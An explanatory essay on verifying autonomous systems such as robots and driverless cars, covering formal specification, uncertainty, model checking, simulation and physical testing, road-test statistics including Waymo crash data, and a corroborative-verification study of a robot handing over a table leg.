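# Verifying autonomous systems under epistemic uncertainty and context-dependent requirements

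## What does it mean to verify an autonomous system, and why is it hard?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it. Examples include driverless cars and robots that follow pipelines along the seabed or inspect mines from the air. Verification means establishing whether a system meets a stated set of requirements. Engineers routinely verify hardware and software, but their methods work best when designers can list the situations the product will meet. Autonomy is most useful where nobody can write that list. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) starts from this problem, in which the system's surroundings vary too much for anyone to program a response to each situation or to test them all.

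IEEE's standard (2024) distinguishes verification, which checks a product against its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it serves its intended use and its users' needs. At its first meeting, at the US Naval Research Laboratory in April 2014, the Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group used the example of a robot that goes to the shop for a gallon of milk. "Get a gallon of milk" is an explicit task. "Cross the street" is implicit, and may or may not appear in the design specification, depending on the route. "Don't run over people" is also implicit, but it applies at every moment. If the designers left that rule out of the requirements, a robot that knocked someone down could still pass verification, and the group expected validation to catch the omission.

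Suppose the robot does knock someone down. The specification may have lacked the rule, or the designers' model of the street may have left out something that mattered, such as ice. The group's list of open research problems includes how to tell these two failures apart.

### Automation and autonomy

There is no generally agreed definition of autonomy. Leahy and colleagues instead use three characteristics: independent decision-making in pursuit of goals, limited human intervention, and operation in a complex and unpredictable environment. They do not include intelligence. They count a robot in an assembly plant as automated rather than autonomous, even if it works alone and cleverly, because the plant's engineers control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict everything it will do, including its decisions.

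If the same robot arm is moved to a hospital kitchen, the prediction fails, though nothing inside the arm has changed. So autonomy, on this account, depends partly on the surroundings and comes in degrees. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that most deployed systems work under heavy constraints. One of their examples is a maintenance robot on a fenced solar farm, a setting that seems closer to the assembly plant than to a city street. They regard such boundaries as a sensible engineering choice because they give engineers an environment they can analyse. The 2014 group was mainly concerned with the harder cases, where such boundaries are impractical.

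### Requirements, models and tools

Verification has three parts: requirements and the specifications engineers derive from them, models and the abstractions behind them, and tools and their algorithms.

A requirement usually starts as a sentence. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Nobody can check this directly before the car goes on sale. By a standard statistical rule, supporting the claim with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million accident-free hours. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would need about eight years to collect them, and the system would be on the road unverified throughout. Engineers instead refine the requirement into reliability figures for the sensors, actuators and control system that together would deliver the required safety.

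A specification is a requirement precise enough for a tool to check. Many specifications use temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few operators for the order of events. One formula will do as a sample:

¬B U T

The formula reads "not B until T", where T is the set of states the system should reach and B is the set of bad states it should avoid. It requires the system to eventually reach T and to stay out of B until it does. This combines the two classic kinds of requirement, safety (something bad never happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). However, the formula places no condition on what happens after the system reaches T, which whoever wrote it may not have noticed. For example, a robot that reaches its charging dock and then rolls down the stairs still satisfies the formula.

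A model is a simplified description of the system and its surroundings that keeps the features relevant to the requirement. The usual model for a system that makes choices in a partly random world is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP as a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each action available in a state.

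Take a robot in a corridor that runs past a staircase. It has three states: in the corridor, at the dock, and at the bottom of the stairs. The last two end the run. In the corridor it can move fast or slowly, with these (invented) probabilities for each attempt:

| Action | Reaches the dock | Falls down the stairs | Still in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Slow | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

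A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let p be the probability that a robot whose policy is always to move slowly satisfies ¬B U T, where T is the dock and B is the foot of the stairs. The robot can succeed by docking on this attempt, with probability 0.50, or by staying in the corridor, with probability 0.48, and succeeding later. So p = 0.50 + 0.48p, which gives p = 0.50/0.52, or about 0.962. The same calculation for the fast policy gives 0.80/0.90, or about 0.889. If the specification requires a probability of at least 0.95, only the slow policy meets it.

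A model with three states can be checked by hand. For larger models, engineers use a model checker, which Dennis, Dixon and colleagues describe as a tool that takes a model and a temporal-logic property and automatically shows whether the property holds on all runs. Probabilistic model checkers compute figures like the 0.962 above. The computing time depends on what is specified. For goals that only require reaching a particular state, it grows polynomially with the size of the model. For temporal-logic specifications in general, the worst case is doubly exponential.

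### What the model leaves open

The 0.962 follows from the probabilities in the table, but whether it holds for the robot depends on how those probabilities were obtained. If the chance of a fall on a slow attempt is 0.03 instead of 0.02, and the chance of staying in the corridor is lower to match, p drops to 0.50/0.53, about 0.943. The robot then fails a test it had passed, because of a one-percentage-point change too small for a few dozen trial runs to detect. Badings and colleagues similarly warn that the best policy for an MDP is usually very sensitive to small changes in its probabilities.

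Two coins illustrate the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. One is known to be fair after many thousands of tosses, and the other is bent and has never been tossed. A sensible person might put the chance of heads at one half for both, but ten heads in a row should change that estimate a good deal for the bent coin and not at all for the fair one. The uncertainty about the fair coin's next toss is aleatory, meaning chance variation that remains even when the probabilities are known exactly. The bent coin's next toss also involves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and which more tosses would reduce.

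*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) follows a learner through such a series of tosses, with each kind of uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the first toss, the epistemic part is 1 and the measured aleatory part is 0. The zero means only that the learner cannot yet attribute any of its uncertainty to chance; the coin itself may still be random. If the coin is fair, the epistemic part then falls to 0 as the aleatory part rises to 1.

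Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic can depend on how an engineer has framed the problem. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, survey 186 studies of machines whose software senses and controls a physical process. They note that weather counts as aleatory when it simply varies, and as epistemic when the designers have modelled it badly or tested too few weather conditions.

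Specialists also disagree about how to represent ignorance. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. They see no logical justification for treating some masses as more likely than others. A Bayesian would still put a probability distribution over the range and revise it as measurements came in. Interval models instead carry the range itself through the calculation. The choice matters for verification because averaging over the range can hide a value at which the system fails.

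The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes three forms of epistemic uncertainty in its guidance on risk assessments for power plants, and they also apply well to robots.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers, such as the 0.02 in the corridor table, in a model whose form is not in dispute. It is greater for rare events because there are few cases to count, and the events that matter most for safety are usually rare.

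Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the form of the model. The corridor sum assumes that every attempt carries the same risk. Suppose that the floor is wet one day in ten, that a slow attempt on a wet day ends in a fall with probability 0.20, and that the robot never falls on dry days. If the chance of docking is 0.50 on any attempt, then averaged over all days, the first attempt still has exactly the probabilities in the table. But the robot is now certain to dock safely on dry days, and on wet days its chance of doing so is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.714. The overall average rises slightly to 0.971, but the robot is much less safe on wet days than either average suggests. The NRC recommends rerunning the analysis under each plausible form to see whether the decision changes. It also concedes that model and parameter uncertainty are not sharply separated, since changing a parameter can amount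 to subtly changing the form of the model.

Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate, because the analysts lacked a method or thought the contribution negligible, and a pessimistic bound can often cover these. Others are possibilities that nobody thought of. For example, the corridor model has no state for a child who picks up the robot. No amount of data about docking and falling would add that state, and no bound covers an event that nobody has considered. The NRC handles unknown contributors by other means, such as safety margins.

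A reactor is at least a fixed plant with documented operating procedures. Leahy and colleagues expect the problem of "unknown unknowns" to be most acute for autonomous systems when people deploy a system somewhere other than the place it was designed for, when the environment changes over time, and when the system changes the environment by its own actions. They want methods for recognising and modelling unanticipated scenarios, but they also say that modelling an unknown aspect of the environment is impossible, so the aim, taken literally, is close to a contradiction. Recognising that observations no longer fit the model is a more modest and more plausible aim.

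### Why correct behaviour depends on context

In the corridor example, everyone agrees that the foot of the stairs is a bad place for a robot, but it is often unclear what belongs in the set B. Context means the circumstances that determine what a system ought to do, including the law, ethics and social expectations as well as the physical scene.

What "drive safely" requires depends on the context. Braking to a halt when in doubt is safe in a car park but may be lethal on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Leahy and colleagues mention a more specific rule, "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", but a car that obeyed it in a street market would hardly move, and ten feet may be too little on an icy road beside a school. The seriousness of a perception error also depends on context. Farrell and colleagues point out that a car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign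 does little harm, whereas one that mistakes it for a 30 mph speed limit may drive straight into the junction. A single error rate for sign recognition would count the two mistakes equally.

"Respect the patient" is harder still. When a patient refuses a tablet, a care robot might show respect by accepting the refusal. If the patient is confused and has forgotten what the tablet is for, explaining again or calling a nurse might be better. Leahy and colleagues distinguish correctly diagnosing the need for an intervention from deciding which one is best, how to describe it to the patient, how far to encourage the patient to take part, and whom to bring in to help with consent. A test of the robot's medical accuracy would cover only the diagnosis.

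Software has always had to be lawful, but designers used to settle such matters in advance as "non-functional" requirements, which describe qualities of the whole system rather than things it does. Once a system chooses its own actions, its lawfulness depends on those choices. Engineers then have to turn lawfulness into functional requirements, which state what the system must do in which circumstances, before any tool can check it. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) called the lack of unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

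Context-dependent requirements also raise the problem of knowledge again, because the system needs an internal representation of its situation to act correctly. Leahy and colleagues admit that it is not clear how to verify that such a representation is right. For example, a car may have a perfect rule for school streets but fail to recognize that it is on one.

### Two research agendas

Leahy and colleagues wrote as the roadmap group of a technical committee in the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. The nine authors come from universities, the car maker Renault, the technology company Thales, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US Naval Research Laboratory. Participants at the 2014 meeting had already raised many of the group's questions. They had met to find out whether mathematics could make it manageable to verify systems with such an enormous number of possible states, and they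 left with a list of open problems. The central problem was how much evidence is enough. *Open-world verification* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) restates the agenda. *Proceedings of the IEEE* accepted the paper in January 2026.

The agenda covers five areas. The first is standards for writing requirements that include ethical, legal and social expectations. The second is semantics, meaning ways to reason across the levels of a system. The rule about the pedestrian involves sensor signals, a decision and a movement of the brakes, and successfully checking each of these separately does not yet show that the car follows the rule. The third is the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system should work correctly (for cars, the "operational design domain"), together with what it should do outside that range. The fourth is new techniques to verify planners, diagnostic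 software and the internal models these rely on, since established practices such as measuring how much of the code the tests exercise do not cover those models. The fifth is a wider view of who needs the results. Regulators, insurers and bystanders do not all want what a developer wants, so an assurance case, the structured argument that a system is fit for use, may need several versions. The paper ranks its recommendations by how soon usable solutions are likely to appear, but gives no dates.

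It deliberately leaves out validation, the collection of evidence, certification, and the verification of AI as such, which it treats as a somewhat separate matter. Verifying AI is hard to separate from verifying the whole system, though. If a neural network detects the pedestrians, then a claim that the car stops for them is partly a claim about the network, and the paper itself lists opaque AI components among the unsolved problems of verifying decisions. *AI and the verification of autonomous systems* (2026), the plan for a workshop at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that autumn, directly addresses the verification of AI. In June, *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) reported that an IEEE guide, P2817, was nearing completion after six years. *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems* (Arab, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) presents it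 as a way for developers to fit the verification process to their needs and resources, since full verification is hard to achieve.

The second agenda, the report by Farrell and colleagues, came out of a June 2024 workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands and is dated 25 June 2026. The workshop brought together researchers in formal methods and researchers in software agents and robots. Three participants (Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Brian Logan) also co-wrote the IEEE group's paper, so agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than if the two groups were independent. The workshop covered a broader range of topics, including validation, neural networks and software architecture, and worked from eleven case studies, among them a hospital triage assistant and a fire-fighting drone. Its report also gives rough timescales for its goals, with shared benchmarks and standard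 terminology within ten years, languages for specifying what each component assumes and guarantees in ten to twenty years, and systems that verify themselves, along with broad acceptance by regulators, more than twenty years away.

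## What can proof, simulation and physical testing each show?

Engineers can reason about a model of a robot, run its software in a simulated world, or test the robot in the real world. The corridor calculation used a model and covered every run the model allows, including those in which the robot fails to dock in a thousand attempts, but it could not account for a wet floor that the modeller had left out. In a physical trial, the floor's actual condition affects the result even if nobody modelled it, but each trial shows only one run.

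### Proof

A model checker searches a model for any way to break a rule. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) gives the example of a weapon that must not fire while its turret is turning. In a very simple model, the turret is either still or turning, and the weapon is safe, armed or firing, which makes six possible states. The model checker begins at the starting state, follows every transition the model permits, records each new state, and stops when it finds no new ones. If it reaches the state "turning and firing", it prints the steps that led there. For example, the order to turn might have arrived just after the order to fire. If it never reaches that state, no run of the model, however long, breaks the rule.

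Formal methods struggle with large systems because each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states. Twenty variables give about a million states, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Modern tools avoid visiting states one at a time, but Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues warn in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (2021) that formal methods can still quickly become intractable for drones that fly themselves to a target. Engineers therefore simplify the model and may leave out something that matters.

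A theorem prover can deal with infinitely many states. An engineer writes down the laws that govern the system and the claim to be proved, then guides the software through the argument while it checks that each step follows. For example, a car that travels at speed v and brakes with a deceleration of at least b stops within v²/2b. If the road is clear for more than that distance, the car stops in time, whatever the values of v and b. No finite number of test drives could establish this for every speed. But the proof assumes that the brakes achieve b. At 20 metres per second, with b at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. On ice, where b might be 2, it needs 100. A controller that assumes 8 can therefore brake too late on an icy road and hit an obstacle, even though its proof is valid.

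Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) surveyed research from 2007 to 2018 in *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* and found that model checkers were the most common tool. Theorem provers were much rarer, which Luckcuck and colleagues attribute to the expertise needed to use them. They also point to a weak "last link" between the verified model and the program code. Unless someone proves that the code implements the model, the verification applies only to the model. Haugh and colleagues note that any later change to the system may invalidate the proof, in which case engineers must redo it.

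### Simulation-based testing

*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) describes a typical simulation set-up with three programs. A scenario generator sets the events in the simulated world, a simulator computes how the system and its surroundings respond, and a monitor checks each run against the specification. The verdict applies only to the runs that were carried out, and only to the world as the simulator models it.

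Much therefore depends on the choice of scenarios. Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of abstraction: functional, abstract, logical and concrete (*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, 2026). A functional scenario might be "a pedestrian crosses as the car turns right". An abstract scenario puts this in machine-readable form, a logical one adds ranges for quantities such as walking speed, and a concrete one fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

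The simplest way to get concrete scenarios is to draw values at random. If the draws follow the frequencies of real traffic, the share of failures estimates the real failure rate, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. But random draws often miss rare events. If one scenario in 10,000 ends in a crash, 1,000 random runs have about a 90 per cent chance of producing no crash.

Coverage-driven testing instead aims to test every region. Engineers might divide each quantity into bands and run at least one test for every combination, but ten quantities with ten bands each make ten billion combinations. Software testers can measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but Sifakis and Harel see no clear equivalent for autonomous systems, because nobody has a complete list of requirements and possible scenarios to cover. One remedy they discuss is to group scenarios that should give the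 same verdict and test one from each group, which greatly reduces the work if the grouping is right.

A third approach, called falsification, searches for failures. The monitor gives each run a score, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian minus the smallest gap allowed. A negative score means that the run broke the rule. An optimiser then picks new scenarios that seem likely to score lower, moving from safe runs through near misses towards a crash. A successful search produces a specific failure that an engineer can replay and fix. It does not show how often failures happen, because the search favours dangerous scenarios, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

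### From the simulator to the test track

Physical trials are slow. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), about eight people needed half a day to set up a single scenario on a track and another half day to run it around 25 times.

With so few runs, the observed failure rate can be far from the true one. The Clopper–Pearson interval, or exact binomial interval, shows how far. Suppose a system fails k times in n independent trials. The upper limit of the 95 per cent interval is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent:

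Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. The lower limit is the failure rate at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5 per cent, or zero if there were no failures. Three failures in 100 trials give a range of roughly 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, so a robot that failed in 3 per cent of trials might have a true failure rate of about one in twelve. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, which works badly for rare failures.

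Fremont and colleagues wanted to know whether simulation results hold on a real track. They built a digital copy of a test site in California and wrote a formal description of one scenario, in which a car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. The scenario varied in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The software sampled 1,294 combinations, and in simulation the car broke the rule in about 2 per cent of them.

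The team then repeated seven cases with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two had broken the rule in simulation, three had passed but lay close to failures, and two had passed comfortably. In 23 track runs, the simulation's unsafe verdict held in 5 out of 8 and its safe verdict in 14 out of 15. In one of the five unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. The Clopper–Pearson intervals are wide, at 24 to 91 per cent for the unsafe verdicts and 68 to 99.8 per cent for the safe ones. Even these are probably too narrow, because repeated runs of the same few cases are not independent.

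Even a low error rate among the simulated passes matters, because they made up 98 per cent of the simulated cases. If one pass in fifteen were really a failure, as among the fifteen tested, the failures missed by the simulation would make up about 6.5 per cent of all cases, compared with about 1.3 per cent that it correctly flagged. The true share of missed failures is probably lower, because the one wrong pass came from a case the team had chosen for lying close to failures, and the comfortably safe cases produced no violations. But those safe cases were tested in only five runs in total.

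Some of the simulated failures occurred when the pedestrian set off late, which the track equipment could not easily stage. When the team fed the conditions recorded on the track back into the simulator, the simulated car still took a somewhat different path from the real one. They concluded that the simulation was good enough to find useful tests but not to support guarantees about the real car.

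### The reality gap

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can miss failures that would happen in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that would not happen, which creates false alarms. Engineers try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality by replacing simulated parts with real ones. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the driving software in a wholly simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical parts such as the control computer, and vehicle-in-the-loop testing adds a real vehicle that responds to partly or wholly virtual surroundings.

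*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared several of these arrangements using a small model car on indoor tracks. One of the two driving systems was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and a separate planner to steer round them. The team also tried mixed reality, in which a real car receives real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. On an easy layout, both systems passed every run in every arrangement. The table gives the number of failed runs in the three cases where the results differed between arrangements.

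| Case | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, harder layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, harder layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The same camera system produced false alarms in one room and false confidence in another, so no simple correction, such as assuming that simulators always underestimate failures, would have corrected the verdicts. Perception seems to be the main cause. Using a real car with simulated images did not help the camera system. When the team bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the real car stopped failing.

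The samples are small. If the depth-sensor system failed equally often in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as four against none would occur about 8 per cent of the time. For the camera system's split of five against none, the figure is under 1 per cent.

There is also evidence that low-fidelity simulators can be useful. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a study in which such a simulator reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. However, reproducing a known bug is easier than predicting an unknown one, because engineers already know which situation to recreate.

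Researchers have put more effort into narrowing the gap between simulation and reality than into finding out which parts of it change a test's result. A more realistic simulated image, for example, may not affect whether the car stops. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 76 per cent aimed to reduce the gap. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour.

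### How many hours are enough?

Suppose a system has accidents at a constant average rate λ. The probability of getting through T hours without one is exp(−λT). The three million hours needed to support a rate below one per million hours, with 95 per cent confidence, come from making the test so long that a system exactly at that limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

0.05 = exp(−λT), so T = 3.0/λ

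Even running day and night, a hundred vehicles would take about 3.4 years. A single accident raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

A system that is safer than required can easily fail this test. One with half the permitted accident rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3 million hours without an accident. To have a 90 per cent chance, its accident rate would need to be nearly 30 times lower than the permitted rate.

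The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. On a strict view, every software update restarts the count. If those hundred vehicles received new software each week, each version would accumulate 16,800 hours, enough to support a rate below one accident in about 5,600 hours. Discarding all the earlier evidence seems too harsh when an update is small, but keeping all of it seems too generous, since even a small change to braking code could be disastrous.

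Conservative Bayesian inference combines road-test results with what engineers knew before testing began. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) proposed a version of it in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* because earlier calculations had ignored that prior knowledge. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible accident rate, which is hard to justify. The conservative version needs only a more limited claim about the accident rate, and then assumes the worst distribution that fits it.

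For example, suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure before testing that the rate is at most one accident in ten million hours. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent of the probability lies just above one in a million. The confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, after T accident-free hours, is then

0.9 exp(−10⁻⁷T) / [0.9 exp(−10⁻⁷T) + 0.1 exp(−10⁻⁶T)]

This calculation reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 830,000 hours, compared with 3 million in the standard calculation. The reduction comes from the engineers' initial confidence. If they start at 50 per cent, they need about 3.3 million hours, slightly more than the standard figure.

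*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to updates by using partial knowledge of how the accident rate before a change relates to the rate after it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a vehicle that stays in the same city as the seasons change. Both methods can use evidence from the old conditions, but someone still has to justify the belief about how those conditions relate to the new ones.

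### What driverless fleets have shown

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same kind of calculation for deaths. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, establishing safety by road testing alone therefore looked hopeless.

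By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is almost the 2016 figure, which is enough only if nobody dies. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

The evidence is strong for more common crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes involving serious injury or death, regardless of fault, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. An exact Poisson interval for an observed count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even the upper limit is less than a sixth of the human figure. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent less frequent, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

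Assuming the taxis average 20 miles an hour, they have driven about 13.6 million hours. This is far more than the 3 million in the earlier calculation, and enough to test a limit of one accident per million hours. The fleet would exceed that limit on these city streets, with about 13 injury crashes per million hours, but human drivers would do much worse, with about 75 at the same speed.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, checked the comparison independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles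 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to its own figure.

The two analyses differ more for individual cities. IIHS found only a 35 per cent reduction in San Francisco, whereas Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. They count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most. The overall advantage looks solid, but its size depends on choices like these.

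The result also cannot be applied to other companies. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, limits its results to the vehicles it studied, and Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage. Tesla had driven only about 380,000 unsupervised miles by July 2026, according to the news site Electrek. Even with no crashes, those miles would support only the claim that its crash rate is below about 7.9 per million miles, which is nearly twice the human rate in the IIHS comparison.

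Waymo's totals also combine many software releases, so the published rate is an average over past versions. The company explains that separating the releases would leave too few miles for each. It relies on a separate safety assessment to approve each new release. The cities in the data get no appreciable snow, so the record is little guide to winter driving elsewhere.

### The dispute over proof and simulation

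Sifakis and Harel argue that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to validate an entire autonomous system. Its parts, its surroundings and other road users interact in too many changing ways for anyone to build a complete model and prove properties of it. But they do not think driving many simulated miles is enough, because a low crash rate per simulated mile means little until someone explains how simulated miles relate to real ones. They also want rigorous criteria for which situations a test campaign must explore.

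Fisher (2021) argues in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that engineers need to know why a robot chooses its actions, which they can't learn from a test that shows only what it did. He therefore proposes a separate decision-making component, written as explicit beliefs, goals and rules, that a tool can verify formally. Engineers would test or simulate the control systems around it, then test the whole robot.

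Fisher also warns that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much. This is a serious objection to failure rates estimated by simulation, because generating random scenarios requires a model of how often things happen. It applies equally to probabilistic model checking, including the 0.962 figure for the corridor robot. It does not apply to a proof that the decision-maker never chooses to move forward while it believes a person is in the way, because that proof uses no probabilities.

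Sifakis and Harel can answer that the robot's belief may be false. A proof about its decisions doesn't establish whether it sees the person, whether the brakes work or what other drivers will do, and the requirement concerns all of these together. Fisher can reply that testing the whole robot misses most situations, whereas the proof covers every combination of beliefs in the model. If the robot does something dangerous, engineers can at least rule out one cause, provided the code matches the model.

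The two positions overlap, since Fisher includes whole-system tests, and Sifakis and Harel recommend combining machine learning with components that engineers can model. Fisher's case for verifying decisions seems right where a system has a separate decision-maker. But the camera system in the 2025 experiment had none, because a single network turned images into driving commands. Applying Fisher's approach to a system like that would require redesigning it to have a separate decision-maker, and until someone does so, the evidence has to come mostly from testing.

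Fremont and colleagues' track runs give some idea of what each approach might catch. They traced four of the six unsafe runs to planning, because the car kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and trying to pass. Formal verification of a suitable planner might have exposed that. But in the run that ended in a collision, the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and during that time even a perfectly verified planner would have acted as if the road were empty.

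## What is gained by checking the same behaviour in three ways?

Proof, simulation and physical testing tend to miss different things, so engineers can check one requirement with all three and compare the results, a method called corroborative verification. If the results disagree, something is wrong with a model of the system, how the requirement was written, or one of the tools. The engineers look for the cause, correct it and run the checks again.

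*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) presents one small example in detail. It includes the results that disagreed as well as those that matched, so readers can see what the method contributed.

### A robot hands over a table leg

BERT 2 is an upper-body humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In the study it helps a person assemble a table, and the team examined the handover of a table leg. The robot picks up the leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person answers, looks at the leg and pulls gently on it. The robot then checks three conditions. A motion-tracking system estimates whether the person is looking at the leg (gaze) and whether their hand is on it (location), while changes in the position of the robot's fingers show whether the person is pulling (pressure). The robot should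 let go only if all three conditions are met.

The team set a target of 95 per cent successful handovers for a factory and 60 per cent for a research laboratory. They compared success rates because models that differ a good deal can still give the same yes-or-no verdict.

### Five results

The first result, from a probabilistic model checker, was a success rate of 99.9995 per cent, which meets both targets. Nobody had measured the sensors' accuracy, so the team guessed that each sensor was right 95 per cent of the time. They also assumed that the person always looked, pulled and held correctly.

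The simulator ran the robot's real control code with a simulated body and a simulated person. In early runs the robot sometimes dropped the leg while picking it up or carrying it, which could not happen in the formal model. The simulator's automatic check would have missed these drops too, because it started only after the sensors had confirmed that the person was ready. The team rewrote the check to start when the robot grasped the leg, and then counted 80 successes in 100 runs. The robot therefore met the standard for factory use in the formal model but not in the simulator.

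To see whether the simulator or the formal model was closer to reality, the team had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg three times, so the simulator had greatly overestimated how often this happens, and the formal model had wrongly left it out.

Ten volunteers then took part in ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In seven of the failures the robot did not detect the person's pull, in three it lost track of the hand, and in two it dropped the leg.

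The team used these results to tune the simulator. They replaced default physical values with realistic ones and made the simulated tracking system misplace the leg in 3.1 per cent of readings. They also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, using trial and error to make missed pulls about as common as in the real trials. The tuned simulator succeeded in 439 of 500 runs, or 87.8 per cent.

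One of those runs ended in a software crash because the motion planner did not respond in time and the control code could not handle that. If such a crash happens once in 500 handovers, 100 physical trials have only about an 18 per cent chance of showing it. Webster and colleagues accept that the crash may occur only in the simulator, which puts a different load on the computer, but they kept it in their estimates as a precaution.

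Finally, they corrected the formal model in steps.

| State of the formal model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor accuracy | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor accuracy | 99.9995% |
| Each sensor read once per handover | 90.0% |
| Dropped legs added | 88.2% |
| Software crash added | 88.0% |

In the second row, real measurements replaced the guesses, yet the result hardly changed. The modelled robot could keep reading its sensors until all three gave a positive reading or 100 seconds ran out, and the model treated each attempt as independent. With the measured accuracies, all three sensors are right together about 90 per cent of the time, so five independent attempts would all fail only once in 100,000 times.

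But the team had measured how often a sensor missed something during a handover, not during a single reading. For example, they counted 7 missed pulls in the 98 handovers where the robot kept its grip, a figure that already covers every reading in each handover. The missed pulls came from people who pulled more gently than usual, so reading the same pull again would probably not have helped. The model checker calculated correctly, but the model applied the error rate for a whole handover to each reading, and only the volunteers' results showed that something was wrong.

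### How much is the agreement worth?

The three final figures were 88.0, 87.8 and 88.0 per cent. Webster and colleagues summarise them as 87.9 ± 0.1 per cent and argue that the agreement gives more confidence than the volunteer trials alone could have.

This seems to claim too much. By that stage the team had fitted both models to the volunteers' results. The formal model's final answer is simply a product of four rates:

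0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The first three factors are the shares of handovers in which the robot registered the pull, tracked the hand and kept its grip. Because they come from the 88 per cent result, multiplying them must give roughly 88 per cent, however the robot would perform in a new trial. The match to the last decimal is luck, since the model's figure was 88.2 per cent until the team added the crash, which never happened in the physical trials.

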